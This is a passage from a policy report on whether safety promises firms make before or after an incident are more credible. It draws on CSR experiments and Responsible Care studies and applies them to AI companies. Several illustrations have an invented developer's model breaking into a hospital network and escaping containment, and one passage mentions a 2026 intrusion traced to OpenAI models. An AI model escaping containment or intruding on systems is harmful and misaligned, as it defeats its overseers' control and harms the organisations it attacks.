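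The comparison depends heavily on how much scrutiny changes the behaviour of firms that are not serious. Late promises would be as reliable as early ones if scrutiny raised the rate at which these firms keep their promises to 68 per cent instead of 60. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) provides some evidence from American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through on a commitment to regulate themselves when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to follow through if they had committed without an explicit threat of sanctions, and less likely if they had a poor compliance record.

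An incident usually brings both closer attention and stronger threats, so on this evidence the attention could make promises more reliable and the threats could make them less reliable. The findings may not apply to an industry without a regulator, because these facilities already had one that could inspect and punish them. A threat to punish one facility under an existing law also differs from a chance that legislators will pass a new law for everybody.

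A company's record may be a better guide than the date of its promise. Toffel and Short, in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that facilities that committed to police themselves later had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution. They found strong evidence of this for facilities with clean records but none for those with more troubled histories. Regulators also reduced their scrutiny of the self-policing facilities. Less scrutiny is reasonable for a facility with a clean record, but in the illustration it would remove what makes the less serious firms comply.

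### The case for and against late promises

A company that makes a promise after an incident knows more about what can go wrong. Suppose a model from an invented company, Larkfield, breaks into a hospital's network. Before the break-in, Larkfield could only promise to test for hacking ability in general. Afterwards, its engineers know how the model got out and which alarm nobody answered, so they can write a rule specific enough for an outsider to check. Managers who previously refused to pay for better containment may now agree to. Political scientists call such incidents focusing events, which Maricopa Community Colleges' *Policy Streams and "Windows" of Opportunity* describes as sudden and rare events that attract intense attention. The threat of legislation also becomes more credible, which gives the company a stronger motive to pre-empt it.

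The same conditions favour crisis management. A company under criticism wants to announce something quickly, and may not have worked out whether its staff can keep doing it for three years. Audiences may suspect this, and researchers can measure that suspicion in the laboratory. A hasty rule may also fit the last accident too closely. Larkfield might promise to seal the test environment that leaked but do nothing about the same hacking abilities in a product its customers already use. Keeping that promise might prevent very little harm.

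Pressure on the company may not last either. *Up and Down with Ecology* (Downs, 1972) describes an "issue-attention cycle" in five stages. First, a problem worries some experts but not the public. Then a dramatic event alarms people, who are also confident that someone can solve the problem soon. They gradually discover how much a solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem. Some become discouraged or bored, others feel threatened, and interest declines as a newer issue comes along. Finally, the problem gets little attention for a long time, with occasional revivals of interest.

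Downs expected this cycle mainly for problems that hurt a minority, arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few, and are not exciting. A break-in at one company's servers directly harms few people, and many people find the technology behind it useful, so on his account public interest should fade. A steady supply of news about AI may slow the decline, though a joint promise might speed it up by making the problem look solved. In a survey experiment on environmental rules described by Stanford GSB (2019), the number of companies taking part mattered more to the strategy's success than how much they promised.

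Fading attention does less damage if lasting institutions or programmes are already in place. Downs observed that those created while concern is high almost always survive, and often have some effect. The Office of Economic Opportunity, which the US government established early in its War on Poverty, still existed when he wrote, although poverty was no longer a central issue and the office had far less money than it needed.

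Concern for the environment, Downs's main example, also lasted longer than his theory might suggest. Resources' *Environment an Enduring Concern*, which reviews a decade of opinion polls, reports that people had largely stopped listing pollution among the biggest problems but still supported protecting the environment. People can evidently still care about a problem after they stop talking about it. It is less clear whether companies feel pressure from concern that people express only when a pollster asks.

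Norms may also outlast the events that changed them. Bénabou and Tirole describe a study by Besley, Jensen and Persson of local taxes in Britain, where 97 per cent of people had been paying. An unpopular poll tax, in force from 1990 to 1993, raised evasion to about 15 per cent, and evasion was still above its old level in 2009. That change was for the worse, but in principle the same mechanism could preserve an improvement. If an incident led nearly every developer to accept outside testing, skipping it might remain embarrassing long after the public had forgotten the incident.

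### The case for and against early promises

A company that adopts a costly standard in a year without an incident has fewer outside reasons to do so, which is why most of the early adopters in the illustration are serious. It also has time to hire testers, try out the procedure on a weak model, and settle what counts as a pass before a product launch depends on it.

An early start also gives a company time to make its promise hard to break. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which is about promises between rival states, uses the term "foreclosure guarantee" for an action that makes it difficult or impossible to do what one has promised not to do. Larkfield could come close to this by giving the testing laboratory sole control of a digital key that Larkfield needs to release a model. This would probably be easier to arrange before the company had a valuable model waiting.

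The main weakness of early promises is that they are often vague, and nobody has yet had to apply them to a real failure. A promise not to release any model that poses an "unacceptable" risk does not restrict the company until a model is ready and someone has to decide what is acceptable. The company may have chosen the word to leave itself a way out, or it may not have known enough to be more specific, and an outsider cannot tell which from the text. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) calls for clearly defined commitments that the public can verify.

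Making the promise stricter may also make it harder for serious companies to keep. Rosenstock notes that a company can send an undemanding signal without changing its behaviour much, whereas a demanding one may be incompatible with competitive success. A serious company that adopts a demanding standard years before its rivals may lose customers to them, and may have weakened or dropped the standard by the time an incident shows why it was needed. The illustration leaves this out because it assumes that serious companies keep early and late promises equally often.

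Spence's argument also applies less neatly to companies than to job applicants. He assumed that applicants enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honest signals. The leading AI developers repeatedly make promises to mostly the same governments and customers, so even a promise that required no sacrifice to make could be credible if the company had made sacrifices to keep earlier ones. A new company has no such record, and its first promise is more informative if making it requires some sacrifice.

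### What these arguments predict

If these arguments are right, the evidence should show the following patterns.

- Audiences should trust early adopters of a visibly costly standard more than late ones. For a free pledge, the date should make little difference.
- Companies that turned down a standard and joined only after an incident should have had worse records beforehand than the early members. Studies that compare early and late joiners, such as those of a climate programme, need to allow for this selection effect.
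- Late adopters should comply less well as attention fades, unless they have also accepted inspectors or binding contracts. If they comply badly from the start, scrutiny is weaker than the illustration assumes.
- Companies should weaken or abandon early promises mainly when keeping them first becomes expensive, for example when a rival releases a better model. The vaguer the promise, the harder it should be to establish that a company broke it.
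- Rules written after an incident should be more specific than earlier ones about that kind of failure, but not necessarily about other dangers.
- The stronger the outside checks, the less the date should matter. In the illustration, early adopters keep 80 per cent of their promises and late adopters 58 per cent when nobody is watching either group. When both face scrutiny, the figures are 86 and 76 per cent. If checks made the less serious firms as reliable as the serious ones, the difference would disappear.

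## Experiments on early and late corporate action

If the signalling arguments are right, audiences should trust a company more when it adopts a costly standard before an incident than when it does so afterwards. Marketing and communication researchers have run experiments that come close to testing this. They typically give each volunteer a randomly chosen version of a short news story about a company, then ask them to rate the company. The ratings measure perceived credibility and related attitudes, not whether the company keeps its promises.

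Most of the stories are about corporate social responsibility (CSR), a broad term for a company's voluntary work on social and environmental problems. Researchers call it proactive if it comes before any bad news about the company, and reactive if it responds to such news.

### Good works before and after bad news

In *The Impact of Perceived Corporate Social Responsibility On Consumer Behavior*, Becker-Olsen and Hill (2005) showed 150 adults from a continuing education programme stories about three real companies. In the proactive versions, each company took up a cause that suited its business. Home Depot helped homeless people, Ford promoted vehicle safety, and Toys R Us worked on behalf of missing children. In the reactive versions, each company responded to harm it was connected with. Home Depot had laid off 1,200 employees, 20 of whom became homeless. Ford's campaign on child seats followed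 severe injuries to fourteen children in its vans, and the Toys R Us campaign followed the murder of a girl abducted from one of its shops.

People thought better of the companies after reading the proactive stories and worse of them after reading the reactive ones. They also found the proactive companies more credible. If the two groups were the same size, the test statistics imply a gap of about 0.9 standard deviations, which is large for an experiment of this kind. The gap in willingness to buy from the companies was smaller, at a little over half a standard deviation.

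Becker-Olsen and Hill also asked people to write down their thoughts. Readers of the reactive stories listed almost twice as many thoughts as readers of the proactive stories. They averaged 1.6 thoughts blaming the company, compared with 0.14 among the proactive readers. Both groups mentioned the company's motives about equally often, but the proactive readers described them as helpful and the reactive readers described them as selfish.

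Groza, Pronschinske and Walker reported an even larger effect in *Perceived Organizational Motives and Consumer Responses to Proactive and Reactive CSR* (2011). They gave 115 American undergraduates an article about an invented company, Mayetta Food and Beverage Corp. In one version, Mayetta voluntarily donated money to remedy an environmental problem, while in the other it was responding to one it had caused. On seven-point scales, students rated the proactive company 2.3 points higher for likeability and 2.0 points higher for how likely they were to buy its products. In a second experiment, with 271 students, the differences were 2.6 and 1.9 points.

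Neither study isolates the effect of timing, because in the stories participants read, the reactive company has done something wrong, or at least been involved in something terrible, and the proactive company has not. A student who dislikes Mayetta for damaging the environment will rate it low regardless of what she thinks of late donations. Becker-Olsen and Hill acknowledge that timing may be confounded with other factors in their experiment, such as how much control the company had over events.

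They also cite an earlier experiment by Ellen, Mohr and Webb, in which consumers responded more warmly to companies that helped after a natural disaster than to those that supported an ongoing cause. Disaster relief always comes after the event, but people don't blame the company for the disaster, so blame may matter more than lateness. An AI company that tightens its rules after a rival's incident could resemble the disaster donor more than it resembles Mayetta, unless the public holds the whole industry responsible, as investors seem to have done with chemical companies after Bhopal.

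### What people think the company wants

Groza and colleagues asked students how much they agreed with three kinds of explanation for Mayetta's donation. The company might have acted on its values, for example because its owners and employees believed in the cause. It might have had a commercial strategy, such as winning customers. Or it might have given in to the expectations of customers and other stakeholders. The table shows the average agreement with each, out of seven.

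| Perceived motive | First experiment, proactive | First experiment, reactive | Second experiment, proactive | Second experiment, reactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values | 4.78 | 3.10 | 5.19 | 2.91 |
| Commercial strategy | 5.70 | 4.89 | 5.67 | 4.69 |
| Stakeholder expectations | 4.31 | 4.60 | 4.75 | 5.08 |

The difference in perceived values was by far the largest. The difference in stakeholder expectations was small, and statistically significant only in the second experiment. Surprisingly, students thought the proactive company was both more principled and more commercially minded. Those who saw a commercial strategy tended to like Mayetta more.

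People seem to accept that a company gains from doing good. In another experiment by Becker-Olsen and Hill, with 108 adults, companies that said they hoped a charitable programme would increase sales were less popular than those that spoke only of helping, but no less credible. The researchers link this to the idea that people become sceptical when a company's actions don't match its stated aims, not simply because it wants a profit. If so, an AI company might lose little credibility by admitting that it hopes its safety promise will prevent a law.

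Perceived motives explain only part of the effect of timing. When Groza and colleagues controlled for them, the gap in attitudes fell from 2.3 points to 1.1 in the first experiment and from 2.6 to 1.7 in the second. Disapproval of the damage could account for much of the rest. The part that motives appear to explain is also uncertain, because the students chose their own explanations, and some may have disliked Mayetta first and assumed bad motives afterwards.

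Yoon, Gürhan-Canli and Schwarz (2006) looked more closely at sincerity in three experiments, reported in *The Effect of Corporate Social Responsibility Activities on Companies With Bad Reputations*. Good works improved a company's image when people thought its motives were sincere, had no effect when the motives were unclear, and made its image worse when the motives seemed insincere. A company in trouble can therefore hurt its image by making a promise that seems insincere, even if it intends to keep it.

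Students' judgments also depended on who reported the good works. In the second Mayetta experiment, half the students read the article as if it came from the company's website and half as if it came from the *New York Times*. The proactive company looked about equally principled in both, but the reactive company scored 2.6 for values on its own website and 3.2 in the newspaper. The result suggests that independent reporting helps a company more when its promise comes late than when it comes early. Groza and colleagues advise companies to announce their proactive work themselves and let outsiders report the reactive kind. This advice is about publicity, and a newspaper that reports a promise has not checked whether the company is keeping it.

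### A good record when a crisis comes

A fairer comparison would give every company a crisis and vary what it did before and afterwards. In *Proactive Versus Reactive CSR in a Crisis*, Rim and Ferguson did this with 371 American consumers. Everyone read about an invented pharmaceutical company that had to recall a vaccine. Half first read that the company had a history of CSR and community involvement, and half read a neutral profile of its finances and products. The company was to blame for the crisis in some versions and a victim of it in others. After the recall, the company announced a vaccination campaign in Africa, announced computer training there, or did nothing further.

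The earlier record raised the company's reputation by about one point on a seven-point scale. Being the victim of the crisis instead of its cause raised it slightly more, by about 1.1 points. The charitable campaigns after the crisis had no significant effect overall. With more than 100 people in each of the three groups, the experiment would probably have detected an effect anywhere near as large as the earlier record's.

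The record also helped the company's reputation more when the company was to blame. It did not make the company seem any more altruistic in that case than when it was a victim. People may have concluded that a generally decent company had made a bad mistake.

This is better evidence for acting early than the Mayetta experiments, because the crisis was the same whether or not the company had a good record. But it still compares a long history of good works with a single announcement, so the advantage could come from how much good the company had done rather than when it did it. Consistent with this, Vanhamme and Grobben (2009) found that companies defending themselves in a crisis gained more from mentioning their CSR if they had been involved in it for a long time, because people were less sceptical of the claim. A safety policy adopted a month before an incident might therefore earn a company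 little more trust than one adopted a month after.

Some research suggests that acting after an incident can also help. Han, Davies and Grimes (2020), in *Recency effects of CSR advertising on negative news*, describe the theory that good works build up a "reservoir of goodwill" that a company can draw on in a crisis. But they also cite studies in which companies recovered some of their reputation by publicising good works after the bad news.

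Rim and Ferguson found one such benefit among companies with no earlier record. If such a company was to blame for the recall, its reputation was better when it offered computer training than when it did nothing. If it was a victim, computer training helped its reputation more than vaccination did. Only about 30 people read each version, so these results need to be replicated. They still pose a problem for safety policy, because the most useful promise after an incident usually deals with its cause, and a company guided by results like these might choose an unrelated good deed instead.

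### When an early promise looks hypocritical

*Corporate Hypocrisy* (Wagner, Lutz and Weitz, 2009) examined what happens when bad news contradicts a company's statements, which the vaccine recall did not do. People learned that a company had stated a standard of social responsibility and had acted in a way that conflicted with it. The statement came before the conduct in the proactive version and after it in the reactive version.

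People judged the company more hypocritical when its statement came before the misconduct than when it came after. The conflict between statement and conduct made the company look hypocritical in both versions, so speaking late did not fully protect it. Because the company misbehaved in both, the difference is much harder to attribute to blame for the conduct itself. Of the CSR experiments described here, this one comes closest to isolating the order of events.

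The likely reason is that people interpret a company's statement differently depending on when it is made. A company that says it protects the environment and then pollutes a river appears to have broken its word or never meant it. If it promises to protect the environment only after the pollution, it may have changed its mind. People can doubt that, but they have not yet caught the company breaking a promise.

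An incident can therefore reverse the advantage of early adoption. Larkfield, the invented AI company from earlier examples, might win trust by promising to keep its models contained while a rival says nothing. If both companies' models then escape, only Larkfield has broken a promise. The rival can now make the same promise and present it as a lesson learned.

An early promise is worth making for the sake of reputation only if a model is unlikely enough to escape. Suppose the promise gains Larkfield two points of public trust if no model escapes, but leaves it three points worse off than a silent company if one does. With a probability *p* of an escape, the expected gain is 2(1 − *p*) − 3*p*, which is positive only if *p* is below 0.4. Larkfield knows more about its own security than the public does. If it expects to fail, it has a reason to stay quiet, which makes an early promise somewhat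 more informative. The charge of hypocrisy penalizes a broken promise without a court or regulator, much like the penalties in the theory of "tying hands".

However, the penalty may also fall on a company that kept its promise. Wagner, Korschun and Troebs, in *Deconstructing corporate hypocrisy*, distinguish between companies that look hypocritical because they deceived people and those that merely behaved inconsistently. Larkfield could carry out every test it promised and still suffer an escape that the tests did not predict. It would have kept its promise, but people who remember only that it talked a lot about safety may not recognise that.

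A good reputation may not protect a company when the news contradicts its own account of its good works. *Hypocrites! Social Media Reactions and Stakeholder Backlash to Conflicting CSR Information* reports six studies of what people post in this situation. People accused companies of hypocrisy both when the results fell short and when the motives turned out to be selfish. Strong credibility left a company more exposed to this backlash. That is hard to reconcile with the idea of a reservoir of goodwill, unless goodwill protects a company from bad luck but not from evidence that it misled people.

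The effect of earlier praise may also depend on who gave it. Vanhamme, Swaen and colleagues (2014) found that information about a company's responsibility tended to soften the effect of bad news if it came from the company, and to aggravate it if it came from a third party. This may be because people discount a company's praise of itself, and so are less disappointed by the bad news. If an outside body certifies an AI company as safe, the company's reputation could then suffer more when something goes wrong. This might benefit the public, because a certified company would have more to lose by being careless.

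Wording can make a company seem less hypocritical. Groza and colleagues report that Wagner, Lutz and Weitz found that more abstract wording and "inoculation" each softened the negative response to a reactive statement. Inoculation generally means exposing people to a mild form of a criticism before they meet it at full strength.

Abstract wording presumably helps because it gives people less to compare with the company's conduct. After a model escapes, "We take security seriously" is easier to defend than "no model will have access to the internet during testing". Abstract wording should help early statements even more, because companies make them before anyone has foreseen the incidents. But if audiences punish companies more for breaking precise promises than vague ones, companies have a reason to make the promises that are hardest to audit.

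Inoculation does not have this drawback. Larkfield could promise to run a specific test before every release while warning that the test will sometimes miss a dangerous ability. The public would know what to expect, and an auditor could still check whether Larkfield had run the test.

### Owning up first

After an incident, a company may be able to reveal it before anyone else does, which researchers call "stealing thunder". *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder* (Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues, 2024) reviews work in law, marketing and psychology showing that people judge wrongdoers who confess more favourably than those exposed by a third party. The confession need not include an apology or any sign of remorse.

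Their own experiments tested what a confession should contain. In the main one, 201 Canadian undergraduates read about a politician called Brian Wallace, an opponent of corruption whose team had accepted money from a prohibited donor. Some students learned this from an oversight committee and others from Wallace. In some versions Wallace also explained why he was confessing, or how his team had discovered the donation. He returned the money in every version.

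Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues combined this with five further experiments, which covered politicians and doctors. Both kinds of explanation made the wrongdoer seem more trustworthy and credible, but no more expert. A company that explains how it found its own failure may likewise persuade people that it is honest without persuading them that it can prevent the next one. With a dangerous technology, the ability to prevent failures matters at least as much as honesty.

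The benefit has limits. *Weathering the crisis (2016)* found that stealing thunder worked when people were not explicitly aware that the organisation's message was meant to persuade them. The press, opponents and competitors are likely to point out that intent when a well-known company confesses. Early disclosure also affects how people respond to emotion. *Implications of Stealing Thunder for the Impact of Expressing Emotions (2013)* found that an organisation that disclosed its own crisis had a better reputation if it expressed sadness than if it kept to the facts, but sadness made no difference if the organisation spoke only after others had disclosed the crisis.

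Disclosing quickly can conflict with disclosing in detail. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues cite evidence that a highly detailed confession helps a reputation more than a general one. They also cite interviews in which crisis communication practitioners said they avoided giving details early because the facts might change. An AI company still working out what its model had done would face the same difficulty. Before the investigation ends, it can still explain how it discovered the problem.

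These experiments compare a company disclosing a problem itself with someone else exposing it. A company deciding whether to disclose must also consider that nobody may ever find out. If exposure is unlikely, silence may serve its reputation better than even a skilful disclosure. Companies are therefore more likely to keep a promise to report incidents when hosting companies, customers or staff could reveal an incident themselves. The July 2026 case falls between the two experimental conditions, because Hugging Face had already disclosed the intrusion when OpenAI identified its own models as the cause.

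### Private rules and support for law

A promise can affect what people want from government as well as what they think of the company. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2019) reports experiments in which relatively modest voluntary environmental programmes made voters, activists and government officials less inclined to seek stricter government regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part.

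This supports the theory of pre-emption described earlier. It also suggests that a general pledge signed by every leading AI developer might reduce support for legislation more than a strict safety framework adopted by one of them, even if the framework prevented more harm.

This experiment is especially relevant to governments because it included officials. They too became less keen on regulation after a modest promise, even though people who work on policy might be expected to look past one more readily than the public does. What they told researchers may differ from how they would act on a real bill, when lobbyists, colleagues and voters would also influence them.

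Malhotra, Monin and Tomz studied environmental rules and compared different voluntary programmes, not programmes before and after a disaster. An incident might weaken the effect by making people doubt that companies can regulate themselves. It might also strengthen the effect if alarmed people are relieved to see the whole industry act within weeks. The experiments on hypocrisy suggest that an incident is more likely to weaken the effect if companies had already promised to prevent what happened.

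### From shoppers to regulators, experts and AI

No experiment published from 2024 to 2026 appears to vary whether an AI company made a safety commitment before or after an incident. The evidence on timing comes mostly from stories about shops, food, cars and medicines, so applying it to AI is an inference.

The inference is reasonably safe for first impressions among the general public. People looked for someone to blame, considered the company's motives, and noticed when its words and conduct conflicted. They have no obvious reason to react differently when the company makes AI models. The effect sizes are less likely to carry over. Students who had never heard of Mayetta had only one article to go on, whereas many people already have opinions about Google or OpenAI, and one more announcement should change those opinions less. Groza and colleagues call for tests with real companies.

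The stories also concern donations. A donation is complete once the company has paid it, and readers can see that it has done some good. A promise to test future models is different because the company has to keep it many times, mostly out of sight. Becker-Olsen and Hill point out that people usually form opinions over longer periods than their experiments allowed. Someone who distrusts a late promise at first may feel differently after two years of published test results.

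Regulators can judge a company on more than the date it acted and a news story, because they deal with the same companies repeatedly and some can demand documents or send inspectors. They probably rely less on perceived motives than shoppers do, though the way officials responded to modest environmental programmes is a reason for caution about this. Many bodies that oversee AI also have weaker powers than an environmental inspectorate, so they have to rely more on impressions.

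Some of the consumer findings might even reverse among technical experts. An engineer may prefer a precise rule that failed once to one too vague to fail, because she can see what went wrong and whether the company has fixed it. She may also give more credit to a promise made after an incident if it shows that the company understands the cause. This is a guess, because none of the experiments on timing described here recruited people for their technical knowledge.

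A better experiment would use the same safety rule and incident in every version, but vary whether the company adopted the rule before or after the incident, whether the incident happened at that company or at a rival, and whether an outside laboratory checked compliance. Officials and engineers would take part alongside members of the public, and the researchers would question all of them again some months later. If people cared about the date only when the company itself was to blame, the harsh judgement of late promises in the Mayetta experiments would have little to do with lateness. If they stopped caring about the date once a laboratory confirmed compliance, late adopters would have a strong reason to pay for outside checks.

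## Statistical studies of voluntary programmes in other industries

Unlike the experiments on how people judge companies, statistical studies can follow what companies do. Most of these studies concern pollution. Since 1987, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has collected yearly figures from factories on the toxic chemicals they release, so researchers can compare plants whose owners joined a voluntary programme with plants whose owners did not.

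Many of these studies examine Responsible Care, the US chemical industry's code of conduct. The industry adopted it after the Bhopal disaster, so the studies also cover two decades of a commitment made after an incident.

### Responsible Care and its rules

The gas leak at Bhopal in December 1984 hurt chemical companies that had nothing to do with it. A second leak, at a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia, followed soon afterwards. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, cite polls in which favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. Only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished between individual companies and the industry. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, write that the industry wanted to improve its image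 and expected stricter regulation.

The chemical industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted Responsible Care almost five years after Bhopal, in October 1989 according to King and Lenox. Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop report that the chemical industries of 45 countries had versions of it by 2000.

Every company in the American association had to adopt ten guiding principles and six codes. The codes covered relations with local communities, pollution, process safety, employees' health, distribution, and the care of products after sale. They specified more than 100 management practices for companies to follow, but not the results they had to achieve. The pollution code required continuing reductions in waste but did not specify how large they should be. King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by redesigning its production process or by using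 less paper in its offices.

Enforcement was gentle, and one of the association's board members described it as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the report, which no outsider had to check. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote, partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors may punish one another.

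Membership in Responsible Care was a poor signal of a company's commitment to safety. The first participants were the association's existing members, and a company that refused to take part had to give up the association's lobbying and publicity work.

### How selection distorts a comparison

The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that the association's members have cut their emissions of hazardous air pollutants by 6 per cent since 2017. A reader cannot tell how much of this the programme caused without knowing what other companies did over the same period. King and Lenox found that toxicity-adjusted emissions from the whole US chemical industry fell by nearly half between 1987 and 1996, so members could have reported a large improvement in those years even if Responsible Care had achieved nothing.

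Comparing members with non-members is better, but the two groups may have differed from the start. Suppose a programme leads its members to cut emissions by one percentage point more each year than they otherwise would. The table uses invented figures to show what a researcher would find if ambitious companies joined, and if struggling ones did.

| | Ambitious companies join | Struggling companies join |
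|---|---|---|
| Yearly cut members would have made anyway | 6% | 1% |
| Yearly cut members actually make | 7% | 2% |
| Yearly cut non-members make | 3% | 3% |
| Apparent effect of the programme | +4 points | −1 point |
| True effect of the programme | +1 point | +1 point |

The same programme can look four times as good as it is, or look harmful, depending on which firms join. Researchers cannot safely guess the direction of this selection effect. Responsible Care attracted large, well-known companies that polluted more than similar firms. By contrast, *Direct and Indirect Effects of Voluntary Certification* (Foster and Gutierrez, 2016) found that plants that could comply cheaply were more likely to seek a certificate from Mexico's Clean Industry Program.

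A programme can also affect companies that never join it. If campaigners or inspectors turn their attention to non-members, those companies may improve too, and comparing members with non-members will then understate the programme's effect.

### Emissions from members and non-members

King and Lenox (2000) used EPA data on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then estimated how much a plant would normally emit given its size and branch of the industry. Plants that emitted more than that scored badly. The study's main measure was the year-to-year improvement in a company's average score.

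From 1990 to 1996, members of Responsible Care improved slightly more slowly than non-members, by about a ninth of the standard deviation in yearly improvement. The gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time, which removes any lasting differences between companies. But that comparison depends on the few companies that joined or left during the period. The study is therefore weak evidence that membership did harm, and somewhat better evidence that it did not do much good.

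King and Lenox also looked at what changed when the programme began. After 1990, non-members' yearly reductions in emissions were about 11 percentage points larger than before, whereas members' were only about 2 points larger. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn critics' attention to the companies outside it. If so, the programme may have reduced pollution mainly among non-members. Another possibility is that members reported their emissions more carefully at first and so looked dirtier than they were.

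In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to deal with selection more directly and criticised some of the data behind the earlier study. Plants were supposed to report the ratio of their output to the previous year's, but a plant whose output had fallen by a fifth might enter 0.8, 8 or 80.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger addressed the selection problem by using instruments. An instrument is something that makes a company more likely to join a programme but has no effect of its own on the outcome. In their example, Dow Chemical might face local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey. That pressure could make Dow more willing to join Responsible Care, which would bring its Louisiana plant into the programme too. Pressure in New Jersey gives Dow no direct reason to cut pollution in Louisiana, so a change there is more likely to be caused by the programme.

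An early version of the study covered 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001. In a standard comparison, without instruments, pollution per employee was about 20 per cent higher at members' plants. With the instruments, the gap shrank to between 3 and 5 per cent and was not statistically distinguishable from zero. This suggests that companies that found pollution hard to reduce were more likely to join, as in the right-hand column of the table. Even at the most favourable end of the margin of error, Responsible Care would have reduced pollution per employee by only 2 per cent.

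The final version, published in 2013, used a larger sample and reached the harsher conclusion that members' plants released 15.9 per cent more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants outside the programme. The average plant was reducing its pollution by about 4 per cent a year at the time, so membership cancelled out roughly four years of progress. The difference between the two versions is a reason not to rely on the exact figure, but neither found that the programme reduced members' pollution on average.

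Joining an environmental programme could increase pollution. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger suggest that some firms used membership as a substitute for cutting emissions. A company that already looks responsible has less to gain from installing an expensive filter.

### Accidents at members' plants

After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, a national commission recommended that the drilling industry adopt self-regulation modelled on Responsible Care, although nobody had yet tested whether that programme prevented accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) published the first such study, *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, using data on 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69 per cent.

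That is a striking result for a programme with so little enforcement, and it depends heavily on the statistical model. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, a set of slides on the study, reports 304 accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. Members' plants had 1.59 of these accidents a year per 100 plants, compared with 1.12 at other plants. The reduction appears only after the researchers estimate how dangerous the members' plants would have been outside the programme.

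Their instrument was the share of a company's toxic releases that the law classed as hazardous air pollutants. Companies already had to control these pollutants, so joining and following the pollution code cost little extra for those that released a lot of them. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that the instrument should not affect accidents directly, because capturing such pollutants does nothing to prevent falls or explosions.

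On this basis, the model estimates that without Responsible Care, members would have had 4.31 accidents a year per 100 plants. That would have made their plants almost four times as accident-prone as other companies' plants, which is possible but hard to believe. The model's estimate for just the kinds of accident the codes were most likely to prevent is higher, at 6.70, which cannot be right because these accidents are part of the total. The two estimates come from separate calculations with wide margins of error, and the main result is statistically significant only at the lenient 10 per cent level. For fatal accidents alone, the study found no significant effect.

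A simpler method, propensity score matching, gave a smaller effect. It compares members' plants with other plants that were about equally likely to be in the programme, based on their recorded characteristics. By this method, membership prevented an estimated 0.66 accidents a year per 100 plants, just under 30 per cent of the accidents members would otherwise have had. This estimate is more plausible, although matching cannot correct for unrecorded dangers. If companies joined because they knew their plants were unusually dangerous, the true effect would be larger. Even the smaller estimate implies savings of about $180 million a year.

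Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that Responsible Care reduced accidents but not pollution because the two goals have different costs and benefits for a company. An explosion destroys the company's own property and exposes it to lawsuits and higher insurance premiums. Managers can prevent some accidents by paying more attention to safety, and workers have strong reasons to help. Reducing pollution often requires new equipment, and a company may gain nothing from cutting releases that the law does not restrict. Responsible Care seems to have worked where it drew executives' attention to a goal that was already in their interest.

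The same reasoning may apply to AI. A developer would lose a great deal if someone stole its most valuable model, so it has good reason to keep a promise to protect it. It has less to gain from keeping a promise to delay a release that could endanger people who will never be its customers.

### After outside audits became compulsory

King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation probably needed penalties applied by "informed outsiders". The association later moved some way in this direction by making certification by independent auditors compulsory, a change it announced in 2002 and launched in 2005. All members had to complete their first audits by the end of 2007 and renew their certificates every three years. Andrew King's article for the Tuck School of Business cites a federal government report that credited his and Lenox's research with a direct role in helping Responsible Care "achieve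 its promise".

Later studies found little sign that certification improved results. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically discernible effect on average. It used difference-in-differences, which compares the change among members with the change among non-members over the same years. If members cut their emissions by 20 tonnes after the audits began and similar non-members cut theirs by 18, the estimated effect of the audits is a cut of 2 tonnes.

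Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, applied the same method to accidents at 1,136 plants and also found no significant effect. This is consistent with the earlier finding that membership reduced accidents, because Li and colleagues tested only what audits added to an existing programme. The programme may already have prevented the accidents that were easiest to avoid. Serious accidents are also rare, so a study can easily miss a modest improvement.

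The results may have been disappointing partly because the auditors certified only that a company had a system for setting environmental goals and reviewing its progress, not that it had reached a particular level of emissions. A company could therefore pass an honest audit and still pollute as much as before. An outside audit of an AI developer could have the same weakness if the auditor confirms that a committee reviews each new model but does not examine the committee's decisions.

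In 1988, government rules covered only 13 per cent of the activities that Responsible Care required, but by 2002 they covered 75 per cent, according to figures that Vidovic and colleagues cite. By then, non-members had to do most of these things too, which left less for a voluntary programme to add. This is one reason to be careful about applying results from the 1990s to later years, or from chemicals to a less regulated industry.

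### What happened to other companies' share prices

Industry leaders also wanted Responsible Care to stop one company's accidents from harming other companies. It did much better at this. Barnett and King tested it with an event study, which uses share prices to estimate how news changed investors' expectations of a company's profits.

The researcher works out how the company's shares normally move with the stock market, in this case from about a year of trading before each accident, and uses this to calculate an expected return for the days after the accident. The actual return minus the expected return is called the abnormal return, and the researcher attributes it to the news. Suppose a company's shares usually rise by 1.2 per cent when the market rises by 1 per cent. If the market rises by 1 per cent in the five days after an explosion at a rival's plant, but the company's shares rise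 by only 0.1 per cent, the abnormal return is −1.1 per cent.

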